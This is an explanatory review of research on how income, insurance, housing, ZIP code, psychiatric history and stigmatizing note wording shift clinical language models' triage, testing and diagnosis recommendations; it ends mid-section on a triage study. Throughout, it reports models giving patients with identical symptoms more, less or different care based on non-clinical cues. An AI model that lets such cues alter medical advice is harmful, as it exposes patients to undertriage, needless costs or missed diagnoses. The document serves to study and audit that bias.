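# How patient history, socioeconomic status and disease history bias the answers of clinical language models

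## What patient factors are at issue, and when does a different answer count as bias?

Large language models are AI systems that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to respond to what users type. In medicine they draft notes, summarize charts, suggest diagnoses and answer patients' questions. The same model can give different answers for two patients with the same complaint because the text about them differs in some other way. For example, one patient may have no insurance, or a line in the chart may hint that an earlier doctor did not believe the patient. Some differences in the answers are medically justified and some are bias, and it is often hard to tell which.

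Such models are already in ordinary use. In 2026, 81% of US physicians said they used some kind of AI in their practices, according to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. TechTarget, however, puts the figure from that year's survey at 72%, with 28% using AI to summarize charts. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organization, found that 29% of US adults ask AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Patients can also share their medical records in a dedicated space in ChatGPT, as CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports.

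### One patient, four added facts

In an invented case, a 52-year-old man comes to an emergency department after two hours of pressure in his chest. He is sweating, and his blood pressure and oxygen level are normal. A model answers that he is at high risk and needs an electrocardiogram at once, then blood tests for heart damage. We can now add facts to this case one at a time.

The patient is uninsured. This does not affect what is happening in his heart, so the urgency and the tests should stay the same. But it would be sensible to change the plan for afterwards to a cheaper drug, because a prescription he cannot afford will not help him.

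Suppose the patient has schizophrenia. If the model now favours anxiety as the explanation and drops the blood tests, it has made a dangerous mistake. The schizophrenia is still relevant, because some antipsychotic drugs disturb the heart's rhythm, which is a reason to read the electrocardiogram more carefully.

He has made six visits this year, but that count alone isn't enough to judge whether a blocked artery is more or less likely. If he came with chest pain each time and a recent scan of his coronary arteries was clean, a blocked artery is less likely. If he came with chest pain and nobody investigated it properly, the visits are a reason for more concern. If he came for asthma, they hardly matter.

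"He insists the pain is severe" and "he reports severe pain" state the same clinical fact, but "insists" hints at doubt. Severe pain matters in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, so it should affect a model's answer. The choice of verb should not change that answer.

Neither ignoring everything except the symptoms nor using everything in the chart would work for this man. Whether the model should use an added fact depends on the question it is answering (how urgent the case is, which tests to order, what to do after discharge) and on what the fact reflects.

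### The four families of factors

A patient factor is any fact about a patient, stated or implied in the text given to the model, that could change its answer. Two audits of emergency triage give the most concrete lists of factors beyond age, sex and race. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested eighteen factors on children's cases, including a few about the hospital, such as crowding. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested thirty-two. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* gives typical phrases of stigmatizing language in records, which is wording that doubts, blames or belittles the patient without adding clinical facts.

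| Family | Examples | A phrase from a test or a record |
|---|---|---|
| Social and economic circumstances | Insurance, income, housing, work, safety at home | "housing instability or homelessness" (Aljohani and colleagues) |
| Past and present illness | Psychiatric diagnosis, substance use, chronic disease | "a history of depression and anxiety" (Zhang) |
| Past use of care and adherence | Earlier emergency visits, recent hospital stays, missed appointments | "a history of missed appointments and irregular follow-up" (Zhang) |
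| Wording of the record or of the patient's own account | Doubt, blame, labels, difficulty describing symptoms | "poor historian" (*Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*) |

These categories overlap. A missed appointment is a fact about past use of care, but when a clinician writes "non-compliant", that is a judgment of the patient and belongs in the last row. Substance use is an illness, but clinicians often describe it in records as a character flaw.

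Most audits began with race, sex and age rather than medical history or socioeconomic status, partly because hospitals routinely record them and partly because decades of research had documented unequal treatment by race. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covered 467 papers on fairness in all types of medical AI. Of these, 55.9% examined race or ethnicity, 51.6% sex or gender and 30.2% age. Two thirds of the papers used only public datasets, so the variables in those datasets probably shaped what researchers asked. Research on language models had a similar focus. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) collected 24 studies up to July 2024. Sixteen tested gender, eleven tested race or ethnicity, and only two contributed findings on socioeconomic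 bias.

### How researchers put the question to a model

Researchers usually test for bias with vignettes, which are short written patient cases. They write two versions that differ only in the factor under test, called a counterfactual pair, and compare the model's answers.

In emergency care, the answer is often a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) that most US emergency departments use. Level 1 is for patients who need a life-saving intervention immediately. Level 2 is for patients who are at high risk, have altered mental status, or are in severe pain or distress. The man with chest pain would normally get a 2. Stable patients get a 3 if they will probably need two or more resources, such as blood tests or imaging, a 4 if they need one, and a 5 if they need none.

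Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than the case warrants, which can delay care for a dangerous condition. Overtriage means rating a patient as more urgent than the case warrants, which takes staff and beds from someone who may be sicker.

### Three routes from a factor to an answer

The simplest way to introduce a patient factor is to state it. Aljohani and colleagues added one line to each vignette, for instance that the patient had no insurance, and changed nothing else. They instructed the models to disregard insurance, housing, psychiatric history and most of the other added facts unless the vignette showed that those facts changed clinical urgency. Every model in the main analysis still changed some of its answers.

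A factor can also affect an answer through a proxy, a fact that stands in for another. Insurance, for example, gives some indication of income. Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that a first name carries associations of age, class and region as well as race and sex. Zhang tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 220 visits from a public hospital dataset and found that it treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater severity. In the hospital's data, White patients were more likely to come by ambulance than Black patients whom nurses had rated equally urgent. The model will therefore tend to rate White patients as more urgent, even if the word "White" has no effect on it.

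That last step is an inference, because Zhang did not measure the resulting gap between the groups. Patients who arrive by ambulance are also sicker on average, so part of the model's reaction may be reasonable. Even then, it would affect Black and White patients unequally. Proxies are hard to judge because a fact that is informative about an individual patient can still lead to unfair differences between groups.

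Finally, the tone of a clinical note can bias a model's answer even when it adds no new fact about the patient. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models clinical notes with and without stigmatizing language. All nine leaned towards less intensive management when the notes contained this language, though the size of the shift varied by model and case.

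### How a model picks up such associations

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next word in a text more accurately. Over billions of repetitions, the model learns which words tend to occur together. If "history of schizophrenia" comes before "likely anxiety, discharge home" in a hospital's notes more often than the symptoms would explain, the model will learn that association. The notes don't show whether the association reflects the illness or the way doctors treated people who had it.

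Medical text contains many such links. In their review of the human evidence, Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of the White medical trainees accepted false claims about how Black and White bodies differ. Those trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower. Beliefs of this kind end up in notes. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* adds that clinicians copy old phrases from note to note, so one doctor's irritation can appear many times in a patient's record. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines an older model trained on hospital notes and discharge summaries, and argues that models trained on such records learn the institution's language and the assumptions in it.

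Training a model on human decisions can also pass on bias. Aljohani and colleagues trained one of their models on the ESI levels that nurses had assigned, and they acknowledge that it may have learned the nurses' errors. Those errors are common. Zhang cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which about a third of the most urgent cases received the wrong level.

After this first stage, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and avoid discriminatory output, which may have weakened the effects researchers looked for first. Young and Matthews gave pain cases to 17 models, some in several configurations, and varied the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons survived correction for the number of tests. The few differences that held up within a single model favoured Black patients. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that this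 later training teaches models to respond carefully when a prompt names a protected attribute.

If they are right, we have less reason to expect the same care around homelessness or repeat visits, which developers may not have considered. A 2026 triage study by Jarrett and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. By Young and Matthews's summary, it found that psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness and substance use changed patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. But this is one study of one task, and the explanation remains a conjecture.

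### Sensitivity is not yet bias

Counterfactual sensitivity is any change in a model's answer between the two versions of a pair, whether or not the change is justified. Unjustified bias is a systematic change that the patient's clinical need, real circumstances or wishes do not justify.

Aljohani and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call every shift counterfactual sensitivity and reserve "potential bias" for shifts that come from non-clinical or clinically unjustified facts. In their view, race, language, insurance, income and housing should not change the ESI level unless they affect severity or the history available to the nurse. Advance warning from an ambulance crew, a recent hospital stay or danger at home may legitimately indicate urgency.

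This distinction was hard to maintain even in their own study. The prompt listed domestic safety among the facts a model must not use. When the researchers added a concern about safety at home, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed its answer to a more urgent level in 32.95% of cases. That counts as a failure under the prompt's rules, but the patients were children, and a triage nurse who moved such a child up the queue might well be right.

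Test phrases can also mix social and clinical information. Zhang's unfavourable insurance phrase describes a patient who "is uninsured and reports delaying care due to cost concerns". The delay is clinically relevant because someone who has waited for days may be sicker. If the model rates this patient as more urgent, we cannot tell from the pair whether the missing insurance or the delay raised the rating.

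Bias must also be systematic. In Aljohani and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, changed its ESI level 40.75% of the time, but the changes split almost evenly, with 20.41% of tests moving towards more urgency and 20.34% towards less. Pooled across all factors, this looks more like arbitrary variation than bias, although opposite biases for different factors could cancel out in the total. To count as bias, the effect of a given factor must have a consistent direction and exceed the noise floor, which is the share of answers that change when researchers rerun the same prompt.

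Bias can also push patients towards more urgent care. In the same audit, adding an active substance-use disorder moved Qwen2.5-7B to a less urgent level in 19.89% of cases and to a more urgent one in 6.53%. Housing instability had the opposite effect, moving 15.62% of cases to a more urgent level. Adding that the child had stable permanent housing moved 18.18% of cases to a less urgent level, so here the better-off patient risked waiting longer. These shifts are measured from the model's own earlier answer, which may have been wrong, so some of them may have been corrections.

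Extra care can do harm. An unneeded scan costs money and may expose the patient to radiation, and an unneeded psychiatric assessment can delay the test that would have found a heart attack. It is sometimes unclear whether an extra recommendation counts as care. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 evaluation of three Chinese models, found that one of them, a version of Qwen, suggested transfer more often for uninsured patients. A transfer can get a patient to a better-equipped hospital, but hospitals can also use transfers to send away patients who cannot pay.

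A model can also fail by giving the same answer when a patient's circumstances call for a different one. Suppose a man is going home after treatment for chest pain, and the model recommends the same expensive drug whether or not he has insurance. The model's flip rate, the share of answers that change when the factor changes, would be zero, but without insurance he could not afford to fill the prescription.

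## How do income, insurance, housing and neighbourhood change a model's answer?

Signs of poverty change the answers of medical language models, but not always in the same direction. In some tests, models sent the poorer of two patients with identical symptoms to the emergency room more often. In others, they recommended fewer scans for the poorer patient. The direction depends on the model, the complaint, the decision and which sign of poverty the text contains.

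### Income and housing in emergency cases

The broadest experiment comes from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. Omar, Soffer and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases in 32 versions each, all with the same clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Half of the cases came from real patients and half were synthetic, as TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare* reports. One version of each case was a control with no social description, and the other 31 each gave the patient a different identity.

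The models recommended a CT or MRI scan more often when the patient had a high income, and more often recommended no further testing when the patient had a low income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the study's main patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Homelessness had a different effect, with the models more often steering unhoused patients towards urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health assessments. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* notes that this was out of line with what doctors would recommend. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment in 74% of cases with an unhoused patient, 77% if the patient was also White and 80% if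 the patient was also Black. Race therefore made only a small difference among unhoused patients. These figures are totals, not increases over the control, so they don't show how much the word "unhoused" raised the rate.

Homeless patients usually have low incomes too, but the two labels changed the models' answers differently. This may be because the models associate each label with different things, rather than associating both with poverty in general. In medical text, "homeless" often appears near psychiatric illness and emergency visits, while "low-income" may appear more often near care that patients went without. Omar, Soffer and colleagues' results fit this explanation but do not test it.

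Aljohani and colleagues also found large effects for housing and neighbourhood in their audit of children's triage. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that a child came from a low-income area, the model moved 8.52% of cases to a more urgent level and 3.12% to a less urgent one. A high-income area had the opposite effect, with 1.70% of cases moved to a more urgent level and 14.49% to a less urgent one.

Lack of insurance seemed to matter less. Mentioning it moved 14.49% of cases to a less urgent level and 5.11% to a more urgent one, but a line stating that the patient spoke English moved almost the same shares, 14.20% and 4.83%. Adding a line with almost no information about the patient can apparently lower this model's urgency rating. Lack of insurance had no visible effect beyond that, so these figures don't show a bias against uninsured children. Private insurance lowered urgency somewhat further,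 moving 18.47% of cases down and 1.42% up.

### The same labels with other complaints

Members of the same research group have since applied a similar list of labels to narrower sets of cases. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used 100 invented patients from a clinic for digestive complaints. A model wrote the cases and two senior specialists checked them. Ten models answered four questions about each of 34 versions of every case, for a total of 136,000 responses. The questions were whether the bowel disease was functional (a disorder without visible damage, such as irritable bowel syndrome), whether the patient needed more tests, whether they needed an endoscopy, and whether to refer them for mental health care.

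The models' answers to the last question differed often and substantially. Compared with patients without a label, the odds ratio for a mental health recommendation was 1.49 for low-income patients, 1.48 for unemployed patients and 1.63 for patients who were Black and unhoused. An odds ratio of 1.49 means that the odds rose by about half, but the share of patients who get the recommendation rises by less. If the models recommended an assessment for 20% of patients without a label, they would recommend one for about 27% of low-income patients.

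Psychological therapy is an established treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, so some of these referrals may have been good advice. But the symptoms were the same in every version, so any referral they justified for the unemployed patient was also justified for the control. Levartovsky and colleagues did not compare the ten models with each other, so a few models may have produced most of the effect.

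Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*. The team gave twelve models 100 synthetic emergency cases, each in 34 versions. They asked five yes-or-no questions about each version and repeated every question ten times, for 2.04 million responses. The models recommended a mental health referral 7.7 percentage points less often for homeless patients than for the control, and 9.1 points less often for patients who were Black and homeless. They recommended brain imaging 4.0 points more often for low-income patients, whereas in the 2025 study low income was associated with less imaging.

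The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the reversal, including the models they tested. Another possible explanation is that dizziness can be a sign of stroke, which brain imaging can help to find, so a label that makes a model more cautious would push it towards a scan. The published figures don't separate these explanations, but they show that a result for one complaint doesn't reliably predict the result for another, even when much of the method stays the same.

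Tessler and colleagues also found that the effects were largest when the diagnosis was ambiguous and shrank when the vignette contained clearer diagnostic information. This makes sense if a model weighs everything in the prompt. Suppose a patient gets dizzy for a few seconds each time she rolls over in bed. That symptom points strongly to a harmless disorder of the inner ear, so her income can hardly change the answer. If she reports only that she has felt "unsteady and a bit off", the model has little clinical information to weigh, and her income can influence the answer more.

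More detailed notes could therefore reduce this kind of bias, and a test made up of textbook cases may miss it. Patients who describe their own symptoms to a chatbot rarely do so the way a textbook would.

### Insurance, schooling and barriers to care

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, the 2025 evaluation of three Chinese models, used 19 teaching cases with complaints such as chest pain, breathlessness and headache. Each case had a version for every combination of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan answered each version 25 times.

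The clearest result was that the models recommended transferring uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. This difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 19 cases, and Qwen accounted for most of it. For low-income patients, the difference was only 0.8 points. The researchers interpret these transfers as possible refusals of care. They found no significant difference in recommendations for advanced imaging, so they did not reproduce the income gap that Omar, Soffer and colleagues reported.

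Effects on diagnosis were less consistent. Changing the patient's income altered the rank of the correct diagnosis in five of the 19 cases, changing education in three, and changing insurance in two. In both insurance cases, the correct diagnosis ranked higher for the insured patient. Otherwise, no group did consistently worse.

In one case where the correct diagnosis was a panic attack, Qwen included it in its top three suggestions 98.3% of the time when the patient had only been to primary school, but 30.8% of the time when the patient had been to university. Linking less education to panic attacks made the answer more accurate in this case, but it would be dangerous if a less educated patient with similar symptoms had heart disease.

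Another part of the study suggests why models disagree. The researchers asked each model to invent patients with diabetes. In China, 43.2% of people with diabetes have a low income, but the share was 61.1% among Ernie's invented patients, 23.1% among Baichuan's and 13.2% among Qwen's. Ernie overstated how common low income is among people with diabetes, and the other two understated it. If models differ this much in what they associate with a low income, we shouldn't expect a low-income label to shift all their answers in the same direction.

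The one test of a finished consumer product found no clear effect. The product was ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give advice directly to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it on 60 vignettes under 16 conditions each, for 960 responses. The conditions combined the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives lack of insurance or transport as examples of a barrier.

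In cases that had one correct level of urgency and needed a doctor within two days or sooner, ChatGPT Health undertriaged the patient in 16 of 112 responses (14.3%) when the patient mentioned a barrier and in 19 of 112 (17.0%) when the patient did not. In borderline cases, where doctors would accept either of two neighbouring levels, the recommendation shifted in 9.6% of responses with a barrier and 7.1% without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

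This does not show that barriers to care have no effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues estimate that they could do anything from cutting the odds of undertriage by almost nine tenths to nearly doubling them. The test did detect a large effect in borderline cases, where the reassuring remark from friends or family raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. Barriers to care probably had no effect of that size in those cases, but the test could have missed a smaller one.

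OpenAI objected to the design on other grounds. It said that people are meant to use the tool in a conversation with follow-up questions, not with a single prompt (Digital Health Insights, *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care*, 2026). In a conversation, ChatGPT Health might ask an uninsured user whether they can see a doctor this week. A test with one prompt cannot show whether such a question would make the advice more suitable or give the user's circumstances more influence over the urgency rating.

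### Stated poverty and a ZIP code

In all of these tests, the patient's circumstances were stated explicitly. Real users may not mention their income, but they may give an address. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, compared the two situations using a single case. The patient has had a constant headache for two weeks that painkillers do not relieve, with blurred vision, spots before the eyes and nausea most mornings. These symptoms can mean raised pressure inside the skull and need urgent examination.

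Wong gave the case to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the kind of models that companies are likely to build into triage tools. Each had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

In the first experiment, the patient added a sentence such as "I'm uninsured" or "I have private insurance through my job in finance". Wong ran each version 30 times per model. Gemini recommended the emergency room in 23% of runs when the patient lived in one of the "nicer postcodes" and in 73% when the patient lived in public housing. Claude recommended it in 63% of runs when the patient had private insurance and in 100% when the patient was uninsured.

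GPT's rates varied by 13 points and do not fit the pattern well. The rate was lowest (87%) for a patient who worked two jobs and had no insurance, and highest (100%) for one who said only that they were uninsured. Each version was run 30 times, so the difference is four answers. Wong treats this result as only suggestive.

Gemini's average severity ratings stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10 for every description of the patient. The model gave the rich and the poor patient different advice even though it rated them as about equally ill.

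In the second experiment, the patient gave a ZIP code and no other social information. Wong chose six pairs of ZIP codes, each with one richer and one poorer area, and took their median incomes from census data. The New York pair, for example, was the Upper East Side ($158,677) and the South Bronx ($24,086). Gemini sent 75.1% of patients from the poorer areas to the emergency room and 63.7% of those from the richer ones, a gap of 11.4 points. The poorer area had the higher rate in all six pairs. When Wong repeated the experiment with less randomness in the model's output, the gap was 11.9 points, and the poorer area had the higher rate in every pair except Philadelphia.

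The other two models showed no reliable effect. Claude's gap was 0.1 points in the opposite direction. GPT's was 2.0 points, but the poorer area had the higher rate in only two of the six pairs. Wong concludes that all three models react to poverty when the patient states it, but only Gemini infers it from a ZIP code.

That conclusion may be too strong. Wong reports a p-value of 0.31 for Claude's tiny gap, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 31% of the time. In a sample of this size, such a small gap could have a p-value that low only if nearly all of Claude's answers were identical. If nearly all of them were referrals to the emergency room, a poorer ZIP code could hardly have raised the referral rate. The figures for GPT suggest the same problem. A case with less alarming symptoms might show that these models respond to ZIP codes too.

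It is also uncertain whether Gemini was responding to income, because the gap did not consistently grow with the income difference. The gap was largest in New York, at 16.0 points, where incomes were furthest apart. But it was 12.7 points in Washington, where the richer area had 2.4 times the income of the poorer one, and only 10.0 points in Houston, where the richer area had 5.8 times the income. ZIP codes also differ in racial composition and population density, and Wong did not control for either.

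Wong searched 2,100 of Gemini's responses to prompts with a ZIP code and found none that mentioned income, cost, access to care or location. The model listed the same warning signs for everyone. A doctor reading one of these answers would find a sensible medical argument and would have to compare it with many others to see that the patient's address had mattered.

Wong suggests that the models associate poverty with difficulty getting a follow-up appointment, which would make the emergency room the safer choice. This is a guess based on the direction of the effect, and even if it is right, it doesn't justify the advice to richer patients. Everyone with these symptoms needs an urgent examination, but Gemini recommended the emergency room for only 58% to 72% of patients from the richer areas, so one could equally describe the result as undertriage of richer patients.

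The study's main limit is that its findings come from a single headache case. Wong also tried a case of abdominal pain, but the models sent every patient to the emergency room, so that case was uninformative. We don't know whether a rash, a cough or chest pain would produce the same pattern. The three models were available by June 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The November 2026 audit by Young and Matthews is more recent, but it varied race and sex, not income.

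### When status affects whether the answer is correct

Wong measured differences in the advice without checking whether it was right. *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz, 2025) scored answers against clinical guidelines. Six leading models answered a high-status and a low-status version of two cases, ten times each. In the first case, a patient has fallen to the ground three times, shaking and unconscious, and has lost control of the bladder. Brain scans and recordings are normal, but the correct diagnosis is epilepsy. In the second, a patient with epilepsy has had a seizure despite taking medication as prescribed, and the correct advice is to adjust the medication.

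The models gave the correct diagnosis in 58% of answers about the high-status patient and 13% of answers about the low-status one. For treatment, the figures were 63% and 38%. These gaps of 45 and 25 points are among the largest in this field.

But the two versions differed in much more than money. In the first case, the high-status patient was a male banker from Texas, while the low-status patient was an undocumented woman from Mexico who smelled bad and wore dirty clothes. Her sex alone could have affected the answers, because doctors diagnose seizures with a psychological cause more often in women. The 45-point gap combines the effects of all these details, so we can't say how much of it comes from income or occupation.

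The averages also combine models that performed very differently, and a gap of zero isn't always a good result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a gap of zero in both cases, but in the first it never gave the correct diagnosis for either patient, while in the second it was right every time for both.

Models are sometimes more accurate for poorer patients. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested how well two models predicted harmful side effects of drugs when the prompt included a social description. One, the medical model Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, was right 74% to 78% of the time for people who had not finished high school and about 60% of the time for high school graduates. It also did better for people with unstable housing and worse for those with private insurance. There is no obvious medical reason for these differences. The social description seems to have altered the model's predictions in a way that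 happened to favour disadvantaged people.

### Telling a model to ignore status

Aljohani and colleagues found large shifts even though they had instructed the model from the start to disregard the patient's background. Bhansali and colleagues measured the effect of such an instruction by running their cases with and without it. They asked the models to imagine that the irrelevant facts were different, and then to answer with those facts removed, but did not say which facts were irrelevant.

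On average, the instruction narrowed the gap in diagnosis from 45 to 27 points and the gap in treatment from 25 to 8, and accuracy rose in both cases. The results varied widely between individual models. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers for the high-status patient, then for the low-status patient.

| Model | Diagnosis, no instruction | Diagnosis, with instruction | Treatment, no instruction | Treatment, with instruction |
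|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 improved in both cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct diagnoses of the low-status patient fell from three in ten to none. Its treatment gap shrank from 80 points to 10, but partly because it gave the high-status patient worse advice. Grok 4.1's diagnosis gap nearly closed because it got almost every diagnosis wrong. Each percentage is based on only ten answers, so a change of ten or twenty points could easily be chance, though larger changes are less likely to be.

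Wong also tried instructing the models to judge urgency without regard to occupation, insurance or place of residence, and to base the rating on the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. Gemini's ZIP-code gap fell from 11.4 to 5.8 points, narrowing in five of the six pairs but widening in the San Francisco Bay Area pair. When the patient stated their circumstances outright, Gemini's spread fell from 50 to 17 points, GPT's from 13 to 7, and Claude's from 37 to zero.

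The second part of the instruction makes these results harder to interpret. A model that assumes the worst plausible cause will send more patients of every kind to the emergency room, and the gap disappears once all of them go. That would be a real improvement in this headache case. For a mild complaint, it would mean overtriage for everyone, and we could not conclude that the model had stopped responding to wealth.

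Two other results are consistent with prompting having a partial effect. UCSF CODEX reports that in the study by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o. Choudhury and Saha (2026), in *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, told three small Qwen models to ignore the patient's background and writing style unless they were clinically relevant, but this did not significantly improve accuracy. The smallest model answered correctly for one version of the patient's story and wrongly for another in 43.00% of cases, up from 36.67%.

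A hospital that wants to rely on such an instruction would need to test it on the exact model it uses and check both accuracy and the gap between patients.

### More care, less care and a different kind of care

The table sorts the main results by what happened to the poorer patient.

| Result for the poorer patient | Decision | Sign of poverty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More care | Emergency referral for a headache | No insurance, public housing, poorer ZIP code | Wong |
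| More care | Urgency of children's cases | Unstable housing, low-income area | Aljohani and colleagues |
| More care | Urgent care and invasive procedures | Homelessness | Omar, Soffer and colleagues |
| More care | Brain imaging for dizziness | Low income | Tessler and colleagues |
| Less care | CT and MRI scans in emergency cases | Low income | Omar, Soffer and colleagues |
| Less care | Change of medication after a seizure | Several at once | Bhansali and colleagues |
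| Less care | Mental health referral for dizziness | Homelessness | Tessler and colleagues |
| Different care | Mental health referral for digestive complaints | Low income, unemployment, homelessness | Levartovsky and colleagues |
| Different care | Transfer to another hospital | No insurance, low income | *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* |
| No clear difference | Urgency advice from ChatGPT Health | Barriers to care | Ramaswamy and colleagues |

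The results for urgency are the most consistent. When signs of poverty clearly changed a model's answer about how quickly a patient should get care, the answer usually became more urgent. We would not expect this if the models simply copied doctors, because studies of human care mostly find that poorer patients are undertreated, as Wong points out. The results for tests and treatment show no consistent pattern. Low income went with fewer scans in one study, more in another and no difference in a third.

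Mental health referrals are the hardest to classify. For a patient with stomach pain, a referral is extra care if the patient also gets an endoscopy, but worse care if it replaces the endoscopy. Levartovsky and colleagues asked the models each of their four questions in a separate request, so their data cannot show whether a model that added a referral would also have dropped a test in the same answer.

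More urgent care also costs more, and the expense is hardest on the patients for whom the models recommend it. An uninsured patient who goes to a US emergency room with a minor complaint may get a large bill and learn nothing that a clinic could not have found. A headache like the one in Wong's case justifies the bill, and the patient at greater risk is the one from the wealthy ZIP code, for whom the model recommends booking an appointment.

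## How do medical history and past use of care change a model's answer?

A line of medical history can lead a model to give the sicker of two patients lower priority. In an experiment on records from two US emergency departments, a history of frequent visits or psychiatric emergencies had some of the strongest effects of this kind. But in children's cases, a psychiatric history made one model's ratings more urgent. These results are harder to judge than results for income because an old diagnosis or a recent hospital stay is also medical evidence.

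### Two errors that doctors make

Diagnostic overshadowing is an error in which a clinician attributes new symptoms to a condition already in the chart, often a psychiatric illness, and misses a physical illness. Suppose a woman with panic disorder arrives breathless, with a racing heart. Either a panic attack or a blood clot in the lung could cause these symptoms. If the doctor sees panic disorder in her chart and doesn't consider other causes, the patient may be sent home with an untreated clot.

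Anchoring is the broader error of settling on one explanation early and giving other evidence too little weight. A past diagnosis can easily become that explanation. When a patient with heart failure comes in short of breath, the doctor may assume that the heart failure has worsened and never test for a clot.

In both examples the doctor is right to consider the history but draws too much from it. Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain kind of breathlessness have a clot, but only 4% of those who also have heart failure do, because the heart failure often explains the symptom. If doctors test whenever the chance of a clot is above 2%, both groups need the test. The history should change which cause the doctor considers most likely, but not whether to test. An anchored doctor skips the test for patients with heart failure, as if they had no chance of a clot.

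There is also evidence that a label can reduce the effort doctors make. Singh (2026), in *Deadly Stigma*, found that patients just above the weight cutoff for diagnosing obesity received less diagnostic effort than patients just below it. The two groups have almost the same health, so the difference probably comes from the label. Stigmatizing language was also more common just above the cutoff in some providers' notes, and the same providers accounted for the paper's result on mortality. Singh used a language model to detect this language, not to make medical decisions, so the finding is about human care.

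To look for either error in a model, researchers need to ask it for a diagnosis and a list of tests. In the two triage experiments described below, models instead chose which patient to see first or rated how urgent a case was. If a model gives a psychiatric patient a low priority, it may have attributed the symptoms to mental illness, but the priority alone can't confirm that.

### How a likely diagnosis can lower urgency

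*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) did collect diagnoses along with advice. It used much the same headache case as the ZIP-code experiments, and the same three models, but varied only the patient's sex and age. Each version was run 30 times per model.

Gemini sent none of the young women to the emergency room, but 23.3% of men of the same age. Claude sent 6.7% of the women and 96.7% of the men, and GPT sent 6.7% and 66.7%. At age 65 the gap disappeared in all three models.

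This may be because the models gave young women and men different diagnoses. For young women, they tended to name idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure inside the skull without a tumour or other visible cause. It mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they named raised pressure in general and listed a tumour or other mass as a possible cause. They rated the severity at 7 to 9 out of 10 for both sexes, but advised the women to book an appointment.

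The diagnosis may well have been the most likely one for a young woman. The mistake was to treat it as a reason to wait, since the condition can permanently damage her sight and the symptoms don't rule out a mass. This resembles anchoring on a past diagnosis, but the cue was the patient's sex and age. An old diagnosis in the chart might be a stronger cue because it concerns the patient herself rather than a group she belongs to, but Wong did not test that.

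### Frequent visits and psychiatric history in real records

Jarrett and colleagues tested whether a line of history could make a model pass over a patient who was about to get worse. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a news release from the team's own institution, UT Southwestern, the researchers took emergency department records from two US medical centers, Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts and Stanford in California. They matched up patients who had seemed about equally ill at first, but only one of whom later deteriorated.

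Three open-source models had to predict which patient was more likely to deteriorate and choose whom to prioritize. When the records contained only neutral clinical information, all three identified the higher-risk patient well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to the higher-risk patient's record and checked whether the models' choices changed.

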